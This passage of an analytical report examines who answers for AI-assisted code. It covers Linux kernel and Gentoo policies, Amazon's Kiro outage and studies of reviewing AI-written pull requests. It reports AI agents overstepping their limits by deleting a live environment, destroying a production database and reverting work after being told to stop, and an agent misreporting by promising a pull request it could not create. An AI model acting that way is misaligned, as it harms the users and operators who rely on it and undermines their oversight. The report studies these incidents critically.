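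Maintainers have begun using AI to review patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a separate arrangement, which Kicinski announced in August, to use Meta's AI budget. Several models examine each patch in the hope of weeding out false findings. An AI may therefore help write and check a patch that carries only human names.

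### Gentoo's ban

Gentoo, an operating system built around the Linux kernel, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. According to It's FOSS, its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, treats LLM-generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it.

A ban deals with the uncertain origin of AI-written code more directly than the kernel's policy does. Because Gentoo bans such code, its contributors don't have to vouch for the licensing of code whose sources they cannot know. The ban also gives reviewers a reason to reject an AI-written patch without studying it, which could save a good deal of time. Time is a concern for the kernel, where a reviewer of memory-management code stepped down over the time "wasted on AI slop", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps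 down from memory management duties*.

But a ban is no easier to enforce than a label. Cook had opposed one for the kernel as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown, another kernel developer, expected people to use the tools without saying so, whatever the policy. A ban would probably stop honest contributors and catch careless ones, but miss someone who checks a model's work well enough for it to pass as their own. It would also give that person a stronger reason to hide how they made the patch, so reviewers would lose the warning that Rostedt wanted.

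Gentoo's rule also covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. Gentoo still supplies the Linux kernel, so users who install a recent version run AI-written code.

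## Amazon's outages and the dispute over whose error they were

Linux kernel patches wait for a maintainer's approval, but some companies let AI agents change customer-facing systems directly, so a mistake can take effect before anyone reviews it. This happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted part of a live service. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had a run of outages that an internal document partly linked to AI. Amazon attributed both the December interruption and the one March incident that involved AI to "user error".

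### The December interruption

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* revealed the first outage in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other resources the tool ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

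Amazon replied the next day that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that only one service, Cost Explorer, had gone down, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the event was limited to parts of mainland China and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence", because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

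Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The dispute is mainly about which fact to call the cause. The deletion required both the agent's choice and the access that permitted it, so both were causes, and calling it "user error" does not rule out "AI error".

In response to the coincidence argument, the technology site Gizmodo pointed out that a person could have made the same error but didn't. Whether an agent is more likely than a person to make it matters more. An engineer asked to repair a live system would rarely start by deleting its environment. If agents do so more readily, giving an agent overly broad access is more dangerous than giving it to a person. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

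Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon first said this incident was also user error and had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the failure was in an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon did not describe the failure.

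### How the agent got the engineer's permissions

In cloud computing, a role is a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do, such as read a log or delete a database. According to the employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. If an engineer's role allowed deletion, Kiro could therefore delete things too. Changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers in these two incidents did not have to get it.

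Inherited permissions suit a text editor because it does only what its user types, but an agent chooses its own steps and may use permissions that the engineer had forgotten about. By starting Kiro with those permissions, the engineer in effect approved a range of actions before the agent proposed any.

Amazon's explanation blurs two separate safeguards. Amazon said that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The request lets a person refuse an action, while the permissions determine whether the action will work if it goes ahead. Broad permissions explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why the authorisation step failed to prevent it. The engineer may have approved the deletion or let Kiro work without asking. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without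 intervention", which suggests the second, but Amazon's public account does not make clear which happened.

Amazon also did not say who had misconfigured the role. If an administrator set it up, the "user" who made the error may not have been the person running Kiro.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon blamed a "software code deployment", the release of new code. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

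Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, devoted the retail technology group's weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages and asked staff to attend, which was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning their effects spread far beyond the part that failed, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

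Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the draft before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. Whoever removed it may have wanted to protect Amazon's AI programme or to correct a draft that overstated AI's part, and the two versions alone are not enough to tell which.

Amazon said on 11 March that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement did not identify this as the six-hour outage, although Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the episode, treats the two as the same incident.

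The briefing note and Amazon's statement may both be accurate. The note concerned a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the statement covered outages within about a week. "AI-assisted changes" is also broader than "AI-written code", since it can include changes a person makes on an AI tool's advice.

Amazon also claimed that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. The outdated page could have misled someone who read it directly, but that reader might have noticed the page's age, which an AI tool's answer can leave out.

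### Whether senior engineers must sign off

The Financial Times also reported a remedy from the briefing note, in which Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The news quickly spread to other outlets, including Ars Technica, which published *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

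In a post on 11 March, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same denial about junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first assertions, but did not say which ones. Wharton's commentary nevertheless treats the rule as having been introduced. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, but neither side has explained the discrepancy.

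Other reports suggest that retail engineers did face more checks. Roytburg writes that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme. Neither report shows that the checks depended on an engineer's seniority.

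| Measure | Where | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems | AWS, after December | Confirmed |
| Staff training | AWS, after December | Confirmed |
| Updated internal guidance | Retail, after the wiki incident | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Retail, March | Denied |
| "Controlled friction" and a 90-day reset | Retail, March | Not mentioned in its 11 March post |

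A second approver could have prevented the December deletion only if they had seen the proposed action. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for an afternoon does not know what an agent will do with it. Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" could describe approval of the action or only of the access.

In the wiki incident, a senior engineer might have recognised that the advice was out of date. But Ginac (2026) argues in *Epistemological Debt* that seniority helps only if the reviewer's understanding of the system is current. In one of his hypothetical cases, the engineer who designed a payment service approves six months of AI-generated changes to it but still has the old system in mind. Customers are then charged twice. The engineer checks the safeguard against duplicate payments and finds it working as designed, but one of the approved changes has made every retry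 look like a new payment, so the safeguard doesn't stop it.

Sign-off also takes senior engineers' time, which may have been scarce. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages.

### How much control the engineer had

The case for blaming the engineer in December is that using Kiro was optional for that repair. The engineer could have made the repair by hand, or given the agent narrower access and read each action it proposed. People who work on live systems should know that deletion is possible, even if they do not expect an agent to choose it.

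*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev accepted this kind of blame after the coding agent Claude Code destroyed a live website and its database. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with AWS's help and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. His self-criticism is convincing because he had decided how much freedom to give the agent. The Amazon engineer, by contrast, was using a tool that the employer recommended, under the employer's permissions and approvals.

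A person who can interrupt an agent still has little control if they notice the problem too late. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) analysed public reports of incidents with coding agents and found none in which the person noticed a problem before the harmful action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, after it but before further effects in 5, and only after damage in 16. In one case, a user typed "STOP" to halt unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work.

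These figures exaggerate how often supervision fails, because someone who catches an agent in time has less reason to publish a report. They do suggest that limits set beforehand are more dependable than watching the agent. After their incidents, several people replaced written instructions with automatic checks on what the agent could do. Amazon was at least partly responsible for setting such limits.

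### The company's share

Amazon had been urging engineers to use AI, and Kiro in particular. It set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked adoption closely. In November 2025, weeks before the deletion, Amazon told engineers in an internal memo that it did not plan to support additional outside AI development tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Ginac notes that two senior vice-presidents, including Treadwell, signed the memo.

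The target is weak evidence against management. An engineer could meet it by asking an AI tool to write a test, without letting an agent act on a live system, and no published account links it to the engineer's decision in December. The evidence that measuring AI use distorted behaviour later is better. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff their volume of AI use would not affect performance reviews, but that employees suspected managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating on an internal AI-use leaderboard after managers complained of too little use. These reports are evidence of pressure and waste, but not of unsafe changes.

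The permissions are stronger evidence because they made the deletion possible. Management decided that agents would inherit an operator's access, and its approval system allowed these changes without a second person's approval. The senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If they were, the people who could have narrowed that access deserve blame for running the risk, whether or not the engineer was also careless.

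Amazon's own method for reviewing incidents supports this reading. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells customers to keep asking why an incident happened and, if they find a human error, to ask why it was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists assigning blame as a bad practice, along with identifying human error without providing training or automation to prevent it. For the December incident, the first answer is that Kiro deleted the environment. The next answers are that the role allowed it, that nobody else had to approve it, and that Amazon gave agents their operators' permissions.

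Amazon followed its method by adding peer review and training, but its public explanation stopped near the start of that chain. In its March statement, Amazon went further and admitted that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". The engineer Lorin Hochstein, quoted in Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026), objects even to the name "Correction of Error", because it implies that errors cause incidents. Working systems contain many defects that never cause an outage, and the overly broad role may have been one of them until an agent used it.

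Elish's moral crumple zone partly fits the case. Blaming the user protected the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, and the engineer did not control the whole arrangement. But neither the Financial Times nor Amazon named the engineer or reported any punishment, so the engineer may have suffered little. On the published facts, the company bears more responsibility than the engineer for the December interruption. The engineer would be considerably more responsible if Kiro had displayed the deletion and the engineer had approved it.

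Other companies say they place accountability higher up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a survey by the software company CloudBees in which the chief technology officer or vice-president of engineering answers for a failure caused by AI-generated code in 46% of organisations, and the developer who released it in 7%. The survey also found that 93% had a formal review process for such code but only 56% always enforced it. An executive who answers for failures has a reason to make sure the process is always enforced, which an individual developer usually cannot do.

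### Credit when the agents succeed

Amazon has since closed its internal AI leaderboard, and Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon also gave engineers access to rival coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

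In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders told staff that the company would rather judge them by long-term outcomes than by AI use or the number of code changes. In their memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they called such measures "deeply flawed" and warned against using them as targets. They also said that these measures correlate well with results, and urged engineers who have not adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. An engineer judged by outcomes can earn credit for good work that an agent drafted, but could also be blamed for an outage that the company's permissions made likely.

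Amazon has been more willing to credit AI for its successes. In 2024 it said Q Developer had saved an estimated 4,500 developer-years on software upgrades, and reported that developers had shipped 79% of the tool's automatically generated code reviews without further changes. Ginac points out that this figure does not show how well the developers understood what they accepted. In November 2026 Amazon announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer.

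Amazon's statements fit the asymmetry between credit and blame that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described, and Amazon gives its own products much of the credit. Goldberg (2026), a senior engineer, does give people some credit by titling the announcement *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*. If the people who built those agents deserve credit for the code, as Goldberg implies, then the people who built Kiro share responsibility for an agent that would delete a live environment to fix a fault.

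## Reviewing pull requests written by AI agents

When an agent proposes a change as a pull request, a reviewer has a chance to stop it. Nobody used that chance when Kiro deleted part of a live service at Amazon. GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on each pull request and who merged it, so researchers can count how often people review AI-written changes. The record does not show how carefully anyone read the code. Surveys help, but they depend on reviewers describing their own habits accurately.

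### How often a person reviews the change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Those figures do not show that reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular, because some projects review very little code, whoever wrote it. So Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from projects that had both. A person took part in 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. People's comments differed more. About 26% of their comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed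 test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

The comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. "No recorded review" includes cases where a maintainer read the code and merged it without comment. A person who wrote only "LGTM" (looks good to me) counted as having taken part, even if they approved the change without examining the code carefully.

The share of merged agent-written pull requests that received no human review may have fallen quickly. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull-request histories of projects in a public dataset of agent activity. In these projects, the share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026.

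However, their results depend on how they classify the developer who started the agent. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones were not examined by anyone other than the author. Agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is better for judging whether a check was independent, because a developer who misunderstood the task probably passed that misunderstanding on to the agent and may not notice it in the result.

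*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used the stricter definition, counting only formal reviews by a human other than the author. It covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The review rate for pull requests without traceable AI use stayed near its early-2024 level of about 80%. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI caused most of it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

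### Why extra rounds of review are hard to interpret

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 active open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. People started 116,874 conversations about human-written code and 6,519 about AI-written code, and AI agents started the rest. When the reviewer was a person, conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code.

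The difference is small in absolute terms. Zhong and colleagues measured rounds by counting the comments in each conversation, and the average for human-written code was 1.76:

1.76 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97 comments

The count also includes the AI agent's replies, so an agent that answers every comment makes conversations longer even if the reviewer takes no extra care. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent promised a separate pull request that it could not create, and the reviewer took several turns to find this out.

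Even if reviewers did write more comments on AI-written changes, the reason might be more careful review or more faults in the code. Suppose reviewers find two faults in a human-written change and three in an AI-written one. If each change contained four faults, they checked the AI's work more thoroughly. If the human-written change contained two and the AI-written one six, they found every fault in the human's work but only half of those in the AI's. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting comments. They need changes with known faults, or a record of the faults found after merging.

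The code changes that followed reviewers' comments do not settle the matter either. In 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, the discussion ended after the reviewer's first turn or turns and a related code change followed, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. The gap arises largely because about two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past that stage. Of those that ended there, roughly half led to a change, a share similar to that for human-written code.

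Reviewers asked for an explanation of the context or reasoning in 17% of their opening comments on AI-written code, compared with 31% for human-written code. They more often simply proposed a change to the AI-written code. A reviewer may see little point in asking an agent why it chose a design, but unanswered questions can leave a team with code that nobody understands.

### Changes both written and reviewed by AI

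*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) searched GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures that AI products leave in text and account names. It identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. The study looked only for AI reviewers, so people may have reviewed these pull requests too.

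Duma and colleagues found AI reviews on about 35% of agent-written pull requests. They sampled only popular projects, which may be more likely to install review tools. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could miss a reviewer that left no signature.

In 208,145 of the pull requests with an AI review, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Such a review is worth less if the product overlooks the same errors in both roles, as Brian Mitchell's two AI systems apparently did with invented citations. A different product may help, but two products can run on the same model.

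AI reviewers also focus on different issues than people do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI-generated reviews from one working system with human reviews. Security accounted for 19.1% of the human reviews but only 2.0% of the AI reviews, while nearly a third of the AI reviews concerned best practices and standards. The imbalance may be correctable, because engineers acted on AI comments about security and correctness roughly as often as on human ones.

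Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the specific code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so projects adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. Projects did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions. If developers had to read most of those, the AI reviews created a good deal of work as well as saving some.

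### Checking code and approving actions

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They received 583 submissions but rejected most as incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. The sample is not representative of all developers.

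Respondents mostly checked agent-written code by reading it. Sixty-three percent compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the differences from the old code, and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

Yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. More than half found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half admitted to sometimes approving code they only partly understood, because a rewrite would have taken too long, and 46% feared having to answer for code they could not fully follow or no longer regarded as their own. If their employers expect them to approve more than they can read, these developers could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

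Developers also have to approve what an agent does while it works. An agent may ask permission to run a command, open a file of passwords or contact an outside service. These actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer who reads every changed line can still miss the most harmful thing the agent did.

About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference is too small to show that careful code reviewers are more careful about actions. Across the whole sample, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside tools without close review, and 21% did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files. People who inspected code diffs were more careful about some dangerous actions, including destructive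 commands.

Respondents who knew about the risks were less cautious. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action more freely than others.

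These answers do not necessarily show negligence, since quick approval may be sensible for a routine command in an isolated test environment, and 57% of respondents said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary. But only 20% logged or audited agents' actions. Without a log, a team may be unable to tell after an incident whether someone approved the harmful action or the agent took it without requesting approval. This is still unclear from the published accounts of Amazon's December interruption.

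### Who should bear the cost of review

Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) wanted submitters to do more of the work before requesting a review. The researchers recruited through GitHub projects and LinkedIn, and 239 practitioners in 31 countries answered their questionnaire. Most respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

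Many respondents thought it unfair for someone to generate code in minutes and leave the testing and explaining to a reviewer. One complained of being treated as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot". Few wanted to reject AI-written changes outright. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted unchecked AI output, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it before it got a review. Many were willing to teach and give detailed feedback if they could see that the submitter had made an effort.

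Respondents also wanted someone to be responsible for the code after merging. Before starting a review, 42% required evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership.

Developers expressed a similar view in the online discussions analysed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026). The paper draws on 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, collected in September 2025 by searching for "ai slop", a search that favours complaints. Many posters endorsed the rule "It's not AI's code, it's my code". One organisation forbade its developers to shift responsibility for a pull request to AI.

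Making submitters responsible gives them a reason to check their work, and the Linux kernel project formalises this duty through its sign-off. But a volunteer who submits one change may never return, leaving the maintainers to repair the code, whatever the submitter promised. An employer can more easily assign repairs to the submitter, at least until that person leaves.

The submitter's responsibility should not reduce the reviewer's. Otherwise each may rely on the other, as the firms that handled the Hyatt shop drawings did. A sensible division would make the submitter responsible for understanding, testing and explaining the change, and the reviewer responsible for checking it independently or refusing to approve it. Maintainers, or managers in a company, would be responsible for long-term repairs and for giving reviewers a workload they can handle. One team in the posts that Baltes and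 colleagues analysed had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. If each review took an hour, every reviewer would spend five hours a day reviewing. Whoever set that workload would be partly responsible for a fault the reviewers missed.

### What evidence reviewers want

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked what reviewers needed to see before approving a change. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. The sample details exactly match those in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so the two papers almost certainly report the same questionnaire and are not independent evidence.

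| Respondents' answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often satisfy them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
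| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited would be among the most useful information | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change would be among the most useful information | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-written code, but less willing to rely on those tests when approving it. These findings are consistent, because an AI system that misunderstands a requirement can write both faulty code and a test that the code passes. Suppose a shop should give a discount on orders of £100 or more, but the code gives it only above £100. A test with a £150 order will pass, but a reviewer who thinks through the requirement will try an order of exactly £100, which exposes the fault.

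About 13% of respondents chose adding a maintainer's name to the pull request, whether or not AI had written the code, while interest in a statement of understanding doubled when it had. Reviewers can test such a statement by asking the submitter questions. They can also ask for evidence suited to the risk, such as measurements for a claimed speed improvement or a plan for reversing a database change.

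Reviewers may not act on the requirements they state. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no clear effect on their decisions. The questionnaire may also have prompted people to think of differences by asking about human and AI code side by side.

### When removing the human reviewer would lose little

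If reviewers cannot keep up, a team may consider letting AI do the reviewing. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find real bugs. They built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. For each bug, they gave an AI agent the change that contained it, without telling the agent that a bug existed. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from the private code of one large company.

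On the open-source tasks, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 47.7% five months earlier. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, but it missed 20.4% of those they had caught before merging. Human and AI reviewers therefore miss partly different bugs.

The agents did much worse on the company's private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. They also had more trouble with large, varied changes. The benchmark does not count false alarms, which could waste reviewers' time, and it cannot include bugs that nobody has found. Newer models may do better, since scores were rising quickly.

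A controlled study of expert developers, which Yang and colleagues summarise, is less encouraging. AI-generated reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. The developers also did not save time or feel more confident. The benchmark does not contradict this, because it tests AI on its own. An AI reviewer may find serious bugs that experts would have found anyway, or its comments on minor problems may distract them from bugs it missed. If distraction is the problem, human reviewers might do better to read the code before looking at the AI's comments.

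The controlled study measured what AI adds to a human review. To decide whether to remove the human, a team needs to know what a person adds to an AI review. The number of extra bugs that would get through is:

*N* × *b* × (1 − *a*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of changes, *b* the average number of serious bugs per change, *a* the share of those bugs that AI catches, and *h* the share of the remaining bugs that a person would catch. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 serious bugs and AI catches 70% of them, leaving 15. If a person would catch 40% of those, removing the reviewer lets 6 more bugs through. If the reviewer is rushed and would catch only 10%, removing them lets one or two more through. The benchmark estimates *a*, but a team would have to do its own measurement of *h*, for example by having people review a sample of changes that AI has already passed.

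The loss should be smallest for short, self-contained changes that are easy to reverse and have reliable tests. Practitioners already make a similar distinction. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 74% of them would accept a minor AI-written cleanup without further explanation if it passed the automated checks, but only 5% would do so for security-sensitive code. The benchmark and the scarcity of security comments in AI reviews support that caution.

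Human reviewers not only catch bugs but also learn how the code works, and someone on the team will need that knowledge when the code fails. Removing the reviewer also leaves fewer people to answer for a fault. The submitter would still be responsible for the change, and whoever decided that such changes could skip human review would be responsible for that decision.

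## Experiments on whether people check what they approve

Public records of pull requests show who reviewed a change, but not how many faults the reviewer missed, because the total is unknown. Experimenters can measure this by planting errors in AI output and counting the ones people miss. In recent experiments, people caught most simple slips but missed many errors they could spot only by understanding the task.

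### What people caught and missed

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. People caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, although every screen displayed those rules.

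The wrong load in the beam schedule resembles this last kind of error. It is a normal figure for office space and is typed correctly, so an engineer will notice the problem only by asking what the floor is for.

Beck and colleagues also compared randomly assigned groups. Requiring people to supply the right figure for each one they rejected led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, though they also rejected more correct figures.

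Programmers had similar trouble in an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). Each of 86 Python programmers judged ten AI-written assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. About half the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about four out of five for both.

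The experiment closest to a propose-and-approve arrangement is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning it broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers readily noticed the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

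In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should then be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, programmers produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

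These results complicate the idea of rubber-stamping. A programmer may work hard and mean to check faulty code, but only rerun an example that the code is bound to pass. That test could not lead the programmer to reject the code.

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how well people choose between engineering designs, rather than whether they notice planted errors. They asked 156 students, including 29 drone hobbyists, to pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drone designs for jobs such as monitoring wildfires. Each student saw every set of designs as 3D pictures, as performance figures, and as both. The students chose best with the figures alone. Adding the pictures lowered their accuracy in most comparisons and drew them towards conventional, symmetrical drones.

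Xu and colleagues calculated the best design from the performance numbers, so students unsurprisingly did better with numbers than with pictures. The more informative result is that they did worse when pictures were added to the numbers. But the students had been told to use their engineering judgment, and one who rejected an odd-looking drone because of a practical concern would have counted as wrong.

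Professionals may do better than these participants. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 of 22 studies of people's reliance on AI used lay people or online crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Skill also mattered in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

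People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An approver who rejected everything would catch every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring whether people leave correct work alone as well as whether they catch mistakes.

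The military study covered only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the machine did not flag. Someone who approves a design has to avoid both. Engineer A, for example, had to notice that safety features were missing from the groundwater plans, even though a missing feature leaves nothing on the page to disagree with.

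### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and suggests that its effect depends on the task. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This does not show that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time. In the emissions experiment, accuracy was unrelated to total time in a simple comparison, but rose with time once the researchers adjusted for attitudes and other personal differences.

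Extra time does little to help people who do not know what to look for. Time pressure may matter more earlier, when people decide whether to check at all. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they accepted work with little thought when rushed. Experiments that pay people to check could easily miss this effect of time pressure.

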